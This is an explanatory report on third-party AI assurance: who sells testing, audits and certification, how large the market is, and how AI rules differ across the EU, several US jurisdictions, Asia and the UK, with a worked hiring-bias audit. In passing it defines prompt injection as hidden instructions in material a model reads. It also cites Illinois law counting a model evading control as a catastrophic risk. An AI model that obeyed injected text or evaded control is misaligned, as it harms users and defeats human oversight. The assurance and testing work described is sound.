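# How differing national and state rules shape the market for third-party AI assurance

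## What is third-party AI assurance, and who sells it?

Third-party AI assurance is the testing, auditing, certification and monitoring of AI systems by organisations that neither built nor use them. Assurance in general means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy and meets stated criteria. Developers and companies that use a system can do this themselves, but there is a market for outside assessors because buyers, regulators and the public have reason to doubt a seller's account of its own product.

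Third-party AI assurance providers borrow their methods and much of their vocabulary from financial auditing, product certification and computer security. The rules they work under vary by country and, in the United States, by state and even city. The accountancy firm EY, citing the OECD, reported more than 1,000 AI policy initiatives across 70 countries, according to Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*. Some are binding laws and others are voluntary codes. An assessor who wants to sell one service in several of these places has to decide whose requirements to design it around.

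### From a claim to a report

Suppose a bank is about to buy software that ranks job applicants. The vendor claims that the software picks out good candidates and treats men and women alike. The bank has never seen the training data, and the vendor has a financial interest in the sale, so one of them hires an outside assessor to check the claims.

The assessor first turns the claim into something testable. "Treats men and women alike" could mean that the software shortlists both groups at the same rate, or that it makes mistakes about both at the same rate, and a system can meet one criterion and fail the other. If it shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the women's selection rate is 80% of the men's. Whether the system passes depends on the threshold someone has chosen for that ratio, and the ratio doesn't show how many of the 76 rejected women were capable.

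The assessor then needs evidence. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists what this may include: the system's intended functions and limits, its training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of how people monitor and repair the system, and documents on how the company manages it. The assessor may be able to examine the model's inner workings ("white box" access) or may see only the documents. Clients often withhold material to protect commercial secrets, and some never recorded it.

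Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed one procedure for this stage in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). The assessor first maps who is responsible for what at each point in the system's life, then interviews each group, from executives and developers to end users and people the system affects. The assessor also examines data, models and experimental results, rates the system against a rubric of good practice, and writes a report with recommendations. The researchers tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method finds problems specific to each system, but they did not try to show that a well-run process causes better outcomes. At the imaginary bank, an assessor using this method would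 ask recruiters how much weight they give the ranking and rerun the model on past applications.

Accountants define assurance more strictly than most. Accounting Today summarised the position of the American professional body AICPA and its Canadian counterpart. They say a practitioner must obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, taking account of risk and materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to the reader), and then report an opinion or conclusion. Technology consultancies also sell "AI assurance", but may not follow the same professional standards.

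The bank's report would name the version of the software, the data, the criteria and the date, and its conclusion would apply only to those. If the vendor later retrained the model, or the bank started using the ranking to decide promotions, the bank would need new evidence.

### What each kind of service can and cannot show

Vendors use the names of their services loosely and often sell several services in one contract. The differences still matter, because buyers use each service to answer a different question.

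| Service | What it produces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test scores or observations of a system's behaviour | How the system behaves in conditions that the tests left out |
| Audit | Findings on whether a system or organisation meets set criteria | Harms outside the criteria, or changes after the audit |
| Certification | A certificate that a product, process or organisation conforms to a standard | Whether the standard covers the risks that a particular buyer faces |
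| Attestation | A practitioner's signed conclusion on a client's claim or controls | Anything beyond the claim or controls in scope |
| Accreditation | Formal confirmation that an assessor is competent and impartial | Whether any given AI system works |
| Runtime monitoring | Logs and alerts while a system operates | Problems that nobody set the monitor to detect |
| Governance software | Inventories, records, and lists of duties under various rules | Whether the records are true |

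Researchers disagree about how audit differs from assurance. Kim and colleagues treat an audit as a check of a system's outcomes, usually after a company has put it to use, to find fault. They see assurance as broader. It includes audits but also covers how the system was built, continues throughout the system's life and helps the client improve it. Other researchers use "audit" for all of this. EY avoided the distinction by calling everything an "assessment" and sorting assessments by whether they examine governance (whether the right policies and people are in place), conformity (whether the system complies with a rule or standard) or performance (how accurate, reliable or free of discrimination the system is). These categories overlap, since a check against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, concerns both governance and conformity.

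Certificates vary just as much in what they assess. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, so a buyer cannot infer from it that a particular product performs well. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), involves tests of the product itself. The accountancy firm KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI platforms had earned an AIUC-1 certificate and reported more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers and for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. In October 2026 the AICPA joined with AIUC to offer an assurance certification on the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

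Oversight of the assurance providers themselves is less settled. When DSIT published its roadmap in September 2025, the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of individual competence in AI assurance. DSIT judged the market too immature for full accreditation or for certifying assessors' processes, partly because a certificate might imply agreement on good practice where none exists. It chose to build a profession first. A consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, started in June 2026, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Its first tasks include a code of ethics and a skills framework.

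### The sellers

The most detailed public count of suppliers comes from the UK. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the country. AI developers were the largest group, at 225 firms (43%). Another 182 were diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things, 84 (16%) were specialists, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and assured it in-house. A 2023 government study had found 17 specialists.

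The figure of 524 includes developers that test their own models as well as those that act as third parties by testing another company's, so it is not a count of independent assessors. DSIT described third-party firms as a relatively small portion of the market. It said developers lead because they can see how their models were developed, while outsiders have to ask. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups thought that assurance from a profit-motivated developer alone would not be trustworthy.

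The specialists are mostly very small or medium-sized businesses, and they compete with much larger firms from neighbouring trades. EY and KPMG bring accountants' experience of issuing formal opinions and many existing clients. Certification bodies bring experience with standards. One of them, BSI, the British standards organisation, tests algorithms and datasets for performance and bias. Security assessors have also entered the market quickly. Schellman describes itself as the first certification body to gain American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and it later became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Sensiba, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2025, runs its AI work as part of a practice that also covers penetration testing (trying to break into a client's systems) and SOC 2, a common report on the controls by which a service company protects data. Many other security firms could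 follow. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counted 93 specialist providers of software security and 867 that offer it as part of a wider business.

Software vendors fall into several of these groups. *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026), from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts the market into policy and compliance, technical assessment, assurance and auditing, and consulting, and notes that many vendors work in more than one. The IAPP left out makers of single-purpose evaluation tools and relied mainly on public information, so its coverage favours companies with broad products. A vendor that sells both advice and audits may not be independent if it audits something it advised on.

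Non-profit and state bodies are partly outside this market. DSIT excluded charities, universities and research organisations from its count because they do not sell commercial services. The UK's AI Security Institute studies the security risks of advanced models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in 2025 that pairs assurance providers with companies that use generative AI. Unlike commercial assessors, public bodies of this kind can test a system without needing the developer's business. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside vendors whom the companies select. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that even the best third-party assessments of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, make too little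 use of non-public information.

### How large the market is

DSIT estimated that the 524 suppliers employed about 12,572 people and contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, of which the 84 specialists accounted for £0.36 billion. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the value of the goods and services they use up in producing it. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the English chartered accountants' body ICAEW, repeated the £1.01 billion figure as revenue, which is a different and normally larger quantity.

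The consultancy Frontier Economics did the economic analysis behind these numbers. DSIT also drew on an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviews with 30 senior leaders in autonomous vehicles, finance and recruitment, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. The survey is better evidence of buyers' understanding than of suppliers' sales. The supplier figures are estimates, and some are imprecise. For instance, the share of firms based in London could be anywhere from 47% to 69%.

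Official projections for the UK's AI assurance market in 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. According to Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, the lower one, £6.53 billion, assumes that the market keeps growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, even if many of today's barriers remain. That is roughly 18% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The higher one, £18.8 billion, appeared in DSIT's 2025 roadmap and requires growth of about 30% a year. It assumes that the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread adoption of AI, and the roadmap does not show how it was calculated. The roadmap's foreword gives the figure as "over" £18.8 billion, whereas the ministerial statement of the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, has "as much as". Because the lower projection extends a trend and the higher one depends on a policy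 succeeding, neither is evidence of existing demand.

The official figure is easy to confuse with a similar one from the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. Its *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* gives that sum for 2030, five years earlier than the official figure, and links it to a forecast global market of $276 billion.

### Why companies buy it

Few companies want an assessment for its own sake. Demand depends on companies using AI and on someone standing to lose if the assessment is skipped. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product" because the more AI companies use, the more there is to check. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* found that the AI sector's gross value added rose from £3.7 billion in 2022 to £11.8 billion in 2024, so on that basis alone the assurance market should be growing fast.

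Some of that pressure comes from law, including foreign law. A study by the UK's digital regulators, which DSIT cites, found that British buyers seeking assurance were increasingly looking to the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits. Liability is another source of pressure. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) lists litigation among the losses that good risk management can reduce, along with damaged assets, service disruptions, insurance costs and mistrust among users. Reputation may be the strongest motive at present, since DSIT's economic analysis suggested that most users of assurance seek it to limit reputational risk. These motives would lead companies to buy different kinds of assurance. A company afraid of bad publicity may be content with a badge that customers recognise, while one with a legal duty needs the specific evidence the law requires.

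Frontier Economics also named four reasons why companies buy less assurance than they might. Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an assessment (information asymmetry). Some of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it, such as job applicants whom a better system treats fairly (a positive externality). Uncertainty about where the AI market is heading discourages investment. The fourth reason is a failure to coordinate.

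### Four ways in which rules differ

Coordination is hardest where governments set different requirements. Fragmentation here means differences between regimes (the sets of AI rules that apply in particular jurisdictions), and it has four dimensions.

Regimes differ in what an assessor must check. Several American states and cities have rules on bias in hiring software, but EY found that New York City's way of measuring bias differed from those in the Colorado and Illinois laws. The vendor in the bank example could therefore need more than one calculation for the same model and applicants. Regimes also differ in what triggers a check, such as the use of a system in hiring or the size of the company that developed it. A strict rule can have little effect if its trigger is narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, judges in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*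 that New York City's 2021 law appears too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behaviour much.

Rules also differ in who may do the checking. A rule can allow the developer's own staff to do it, require an outsider, or allow only accredited bodies. The proposals that the Center for Democracy and Technology reviewed in 2026 also include a single national testing entity and assessors who work inside AI companies. Finally, rules differ in timing. A duty may apply before release, at fixed intervals or after a major change, and laws take effect on different dates.

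Terminology also differs between countries. British officials speak of "AI assurance" where the American standards agency NIST speaks of "AI risk management", and DSIT found that such differences make the market hard for suppliers and buyers to navigate. A shared glossary would reduce that confusion, but it would not help a vendor whose customers' regulators require different tests, by different people, at different times.

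## What must businesses that sell or use AI have checked in each jurisdiction?

Most rules for ordinary commercial AI leave the checking to the business that sells or uses the system. New York City, however, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software before they use it. The EU will require an outside assessor for some biometric systems and some products that contain AI. Elsewhere, companies that hire an assessor usually do so by choice or for help with a duty they could legally handle in-house.

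The table compares ten regimes as they stood in early December 2026. It omits the separate laws on developers of frontier models.

| Regime | What the business must check or provide | What triggers the duty | Who may do the checking | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Use in a listed high-risk area, or a safety role in certain regulated products | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body for some biometrics and products | Before sale and after a substantial change, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
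| New York City | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Software that substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision | An independent auditor | Within the year before use |
| Colorado | Notices, records and human review | A tool that materially influences a consequential decision | The business | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Notice to workers; no discriminatory effect | AI in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | The law names no assessor | Since January 2026 |
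| California | Notices, opt-outs and a privacy risk assessment | A tool that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | The business | Notices from January 2027; assessments of existing uses by the end of 2027 |
| South Korea | Risk management, explanations, human supervision, records | A "high-impact" use, such as hiring or lending | The business; the law encourages outside certification | Since January 2026, with a grace period on fines |
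| Singapore | Nothing specific to AI; voluntary tests and process checks | The company's choice | The company or an outside tester | Any time |
| Japan | Nothing specific to AI; voluntary guidelines | The company's choice | The company | Any time |
| China | Training data, generated content and refusals | A public service able to shape opinion or mobilise people | The provider or an outside assessor, followed by official review | Before launch |
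| UK | Nothing specific to AI; general equality and data protection duties | Depends on the general law | Usually the business | Depends on the general law |

### The EU's high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member states. Most of its checking duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system.

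A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if the system does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise has no material influence on decisions, unless the system profiles people.

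AI is also high-risk when it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and EU product law already requires third-party assessment of that product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a classification borrowed from older product laws takes too little account of the risks that AI adds. Legislators wrote those laws with mechanical or medical hazards in mind, so a product that counted as low-risk before it contained AI may stay outside the high-risk rules.

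Every high-risk system under these two routes needs a conformity assessment before sale, but the procedure depends on the category. Jacobs and colleagues show that for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider must use "internal control", which means its own staff carry out the assessment. The staff check the quality management system and the technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirm that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system match the documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A provider of hiring software can pay a consultant to help, but the consultant's approval has no legal standing.

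Providers of biometric systems, the remaining category, may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the documentation. It can inspect training and test data, demand more tests or run them itself, and, if other reasonable means have failed, examine the trained model and its parameters. Few commercial assessors elsewhere have a legal right to this much access.

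For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Many medical devices therefore go to a notified body that would have examined them anyway. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do this, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

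Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists one, regulators presume that a system that conforms to it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

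Until the set of standards is complete or the Commission fills the gap with common specifications, a biometric provider cannot use internal control and has to pay a notified body for the assessment. Once the standards arrive, providers can do some of that work in-house. The AI Act may therefore not create a large and permanent market for compulsory third-party checks, since it requires them for few categories of system and some of those categories can shrink.

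### How many notified bodies are there?

To do this work, an accredited assessor also needs designation, which gives it legal authority. The national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. According to *Notification*, guidance from Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator for networks and telecoms, only bodies that have completed this process may perform third-party conformity assessment under the Act. The guidance also describes notified bodies as necessary for high-risk systems in general, which is too broad, because hiring software and most other Annex III systems don't need one.

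DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced in March that it was the first body to gain accreditation for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch accreditation council approved it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Accreditation comes before designation, so it does not by itself make DEKRA a notified body. Company announcements can suggest who is preparing to enter the market. The authoritative count of assessors that may issue certificates is the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which lists an assessor only after a member state has notified it.

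Assessment capacity is a particular worry for medical devices, many of which must be assessed by a notified body. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that there would be less than two years to designate assessors and then assess the devices, and thought that was unlikely to be enough. It also expected the late standards to make assessments more complex. Its members would do this work, so they know how long it takes, but they also have reason to ask for more time and simpler designation procedures.

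### What the EU postponed

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed both dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed the delay on late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with each change marked.

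Systems already on the market get further relief. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and sell that version for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The rule gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid large redesigns, although AI products change often enough that many will lose the exemption.

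The amending law also changed who may assess what:

- Notified bodies that already assess regulated products may assess the AI in them too, if their existing notification covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- Machinery moved out of the AI Act's ordinary assessment system. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
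- The Commission took responsibility for assessing certain systems before sale, where the EU's AI Office supervises them and the law requires a third-party check. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model underneath.
- High-risk systems that meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on products with digital elements, count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A vendor can use one set of security evidence for both laws.

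In a March announcement, DEKRA urged manufacturers of biometric systems to get certified before the August 2026 deadline. Four months later the deadline was postponed by 16 months, so those manufacturers no longer had an urgent legal reason to buy certification from suppliers such as DEKRA.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an audit of software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Under the city's narrow definition, the software's output must be the only factor in the decision, weigh more than any other factor, or override conclusions that people reached by other means. An employer that treats a score as one consideration among several may not need an audit, and few employers appear to have published one.

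Where the law applies, an independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, cannot work for the employer or vendor, and cannot have a significant financial interest in either. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and can reach $1,500 for later ones.

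The required test uses impact ratios to compare how often the tool favours different groups. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark, and it does not require tests of accuracy, age bias, disability bias or security.

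### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado nearly created a much broader demand for assessments. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required businesses to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which dropped the impact assessments. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described the bill as having broad bipartisan support. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to fears of overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the EU's own delay.

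Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act still creates duties where an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises these duties as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law covers decisions on hiring, promotion, pay and performance. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* advises employers to work out which tools may fall under it and what notices, records and review processes they may need. A business can buy software to manage these duties, but the work is closer to record-keeping than to testing a model.

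The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. In late October the state's attorney general was still consulting on draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would arrive too close to that date. The attorney general's office had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise is not binding and does not define those terms, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules are published. The Chamber represents companies that would bear the costs, but its complaint about planning is reasonable, because a vendor cannot finish designing a compliance product until the state settles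 what counts as material influence.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for those groups. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI in recruitment, promotion, discipline and similar decisions. The law does not require an audit or prescribe a formula for measuring discriminatory effect. A careful employer may still commission a bias test, because otherwise it would learn of a discriminatory effect only when someone complained.

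California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law start on the same day as Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different", partly because California's rules reach only businesses that its privacy law already covers. California's rules also apply only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law covers tools that materially influence a decision. If a recruiter understands a tool's ranking of applicants, also reads the applications and has the authority to overrule the tool, that involvement can take the tool outside California's rules, but Colorado's law may still cover it.

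California's rules set a stricter test of independence for checks on security than for checks on automated decisions. A business that uses a covered tool for a significant decision must assess the privacy risks, but it can do so itself. Some businesses must also have a yearly cybersecurity audit by a qualified, objective and independent professional, who may be an employee but must be free of influence from the business being audited. The first audit reports are due from the largest companies in April 2028.

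### South Korea, Singapore, Japan and China

South Korea has the broadest AI statute of the four. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and imposes duties on operators of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, transport, lending and recruitment. These operators must have a risk management plan, a way to explain results where technically possible, measures to protect users, human supervision, and records of these measures. A company decides for itself whether its system is high-impact, though it can ask the science ministry to confirm.

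Under the Korean law, operators must "endeavour" to obtain outside verification or certification and to assess effects on people's basic rights, but neither is compulsory. Government bodies, however, must give priority to certified products when they choose high-impact AI. This preference gives vendors that want public contracts a commercial reason to pay an assessor, though vendors that sell only to private firms can ignore it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

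Singapore relies on voluntary testing. Its AI Verify framework, which the government launched in 2022, combines process checks with software that tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. A company can run the tests itself or have a third party run them. The report describes what the company did and found, but it gives no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. Singapore later published guidance on testing applications built on large language models, including tests for invented answers, harmful content, data leaks and prompt injection. It has also produced tables, called crosswalks, that map its framework onto foreign standards.

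Japan's approach has similar legal force but puts less emphasis on testing tools. The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in 2024, set out principles and checklists for developers, providers and business users. A 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. Companies are expected to cooperate, but the law has no penalties of its own. Only the AI-specific measures are voluntary in both countries, since ordinary privacy, consumer and sector laws still apply.

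China requires more before launch, but for a narrower group of services. Since August 2023, providers of public generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Providers may do the assessment themselves or hire an outside assessor, but the most important check is by officials, who review the submission and can run their own tests.

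In 2024, a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set unusually exact criteria. Assessors had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. They also had to test the model with at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of questions from a forbidden list and no more than 5% from a permissible list. A national standard succeeded it in November 2025.

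The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means safety, and the 2024 document included political content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights among the risks. A Chinese security assessment therefore has little in common with a Western penetration test. It also does not cover many business systems, because the 2023 rules exclude generative AI that a company uses internally and does not offer to the public. If such a system makes automated decisions about people, the personal information law still requires an impact assessment, which the company can do itself.

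### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK has no general AI law that requires businesses to have their systems assessed. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest decisions. Regulators apply these principles through the laws they already enforce, so a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may face quite different questions about similar software.

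Companies do have duties under general law. Data protection rules require an impact assessment when a planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk, and the Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination whether a person or software causes it. Regulators can also carry out their own audits. The Information Commissioner's Office audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools and in November 2024 reported almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name. The companies took part voluntarily, so they may have been more careful than the rest of the market.

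### One hiring tool in four places

The bank's hiring software from the previous section illustrates the differences. Suppose its vendor sells it in New York, Germany, Singapore and the UK, and it shortlists applicants with little human input. An auditor in New York obtains records for 1,000 past applicants. This example includes only two racial groups to keep the arithmetic short, but a real audit would usually cover more.

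| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 132 | 44% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 108 | 36% | 0.82 |
| Black men | 200 | 68 | 34% | 0.77 |
| Black women | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.59 |

White men were shortlisted at the highest rate, 44%, so the auditor divides every group's rate by 44%. The rate for Black women was 26%, which gives a ratio of 0.59. Comparing applicants by sex or race alone shows smaller gaps. The software shortlisted 32% of all women and 40% of all men, a ratio of 0.80, and 30% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.75. New York also requires ratios for combined categories of sex and race, without which the report would not show the largest gap.

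The employer publishes these figures and can keep using the software under Local Law 144. American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city did not make that figure a legal limit. A ratio of 0.59 could still help a rejected applicant in a lawsuit under other laws. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. With 20 applicants in a group, one more or one fewer on the shortlist changes the group's selection rate by five percentage points and, in this example, its impact ratio by about 0.11. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but this group would have to stay in because 20 out of 1,000 is exactly 2%.

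In Germany, the New York report would cover a small part of the required documentation. When the AI Act's duties begin to apply to new hiring systems in December 2027, the vendor will need documents on its system's purpose, training data, known risks, accuracy, resistance to errors and attacks, logging, and human oversight. It will also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. The vendor can assess all this itself. The employer will have to tell candidates that it uses the system, keep logs, and act on signs of serious risk. Even before December 2027, the employer must comply with data protection and equal treatment law, including limits on fully automated decisions.

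The race figures could be hard to reproduce in Germany, where employers seldom record applicants' race. The European Union's amended rules let a provider process such data to detect bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Among other conditions, no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this could stop the vendor from giving the records to an outside auditor. The auditor might instead have to send test code to the vendor and get back only totals. Sex is not in the same protected category of data, so comparing men and women would be easier.

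German employment law can also create work for outside experts. Where a company has a works council, an elected body representing employees, management usually needs its agreement before introducing software that can monitor staff or setting guidelines for selecting them. If the council has to assess the use of AI, the law treats an expert adviser as necessary, and the employer pays. That expert works for the council, whereas a New York auditor usually works for the employer or the vendor.

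In Singapore the vendor could run AI Verify's fairness and robustness tests and give customers the report, but it would not have to. A customer would want to know whether the software disadvantages people on grounds covered by the Workplace Fairness Act, which parliament passed in 2025 and the government plans to bring into force in 2027. These grounds include age, nationality, caregiving responsibilities, language ability and disability, none of which are part of New York's calculation.

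A British employer would need to assess the risks to applicants' data and would have to be able to justify the gaps in the table. Under the Equality Act, a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer would benefit from evidence that the New York auditor did not have to collect, on whether the ranking predicts how well people do the job and whether another method would predict it as well with smaller gaps between groups.

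## What do the rules for frontier models ask of outside auditors?

Developers of frontier models face a separate set of rules, which apply based on how much computing power went into a model and, for some duties, how large the company is, regardless of how customers use the model. Illinois is the only US state that requires these developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. California and New York make developers describe how they use outside evaluators but do not require them to hire any. In the EU, developers that sign a code of practice agree to have outsiders test their riskiest models. At the White House in September 2026, six companies also voluntarily committed to external audits.

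These rules call for both audits of whether a company did what the law and its own policies require and evaluations of what its models can do, such as whether they can give expert help with making a pathogen. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Compliance is easier to check, but passing a compliance audit means little if the company's policies are weak.

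### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²⁵ qualifies. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that these definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, so the three laws should mostly cover the same companies.

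From January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework must cover topics such as mitigations, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the framework must also explain.

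Each year, the auditor must determine whether the developer has complied with its framework. Suppose the framework requires a test of biological weapons knowledge before every release, and a senior safety officer's approval for any model that scores above 60%. The auditor would check the date of the test, the score and the approval. If a model scored 70% and nobody approved its release, the auditor would have to report and explain the deviation. If the developer had set the threshold at 90%, the same release would have complied.

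The Act does not require the auditor to test the model, but the auditor has reasons to look beyond the paperwork. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor can hardly check such statements without studying test results. The auditor's report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them real authority.

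The audit's scope is open to argument. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. The Act's text refers more narrowly to "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and the audits themselves. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so a developer could claim that its incident reports fall outside the audit. However, the Act lets developers follow approved federal rules instead of the Illinois ones only if those rules require equivalent outside audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting, which suggests that legislators meant the Illinois audit to cover incident reports too.

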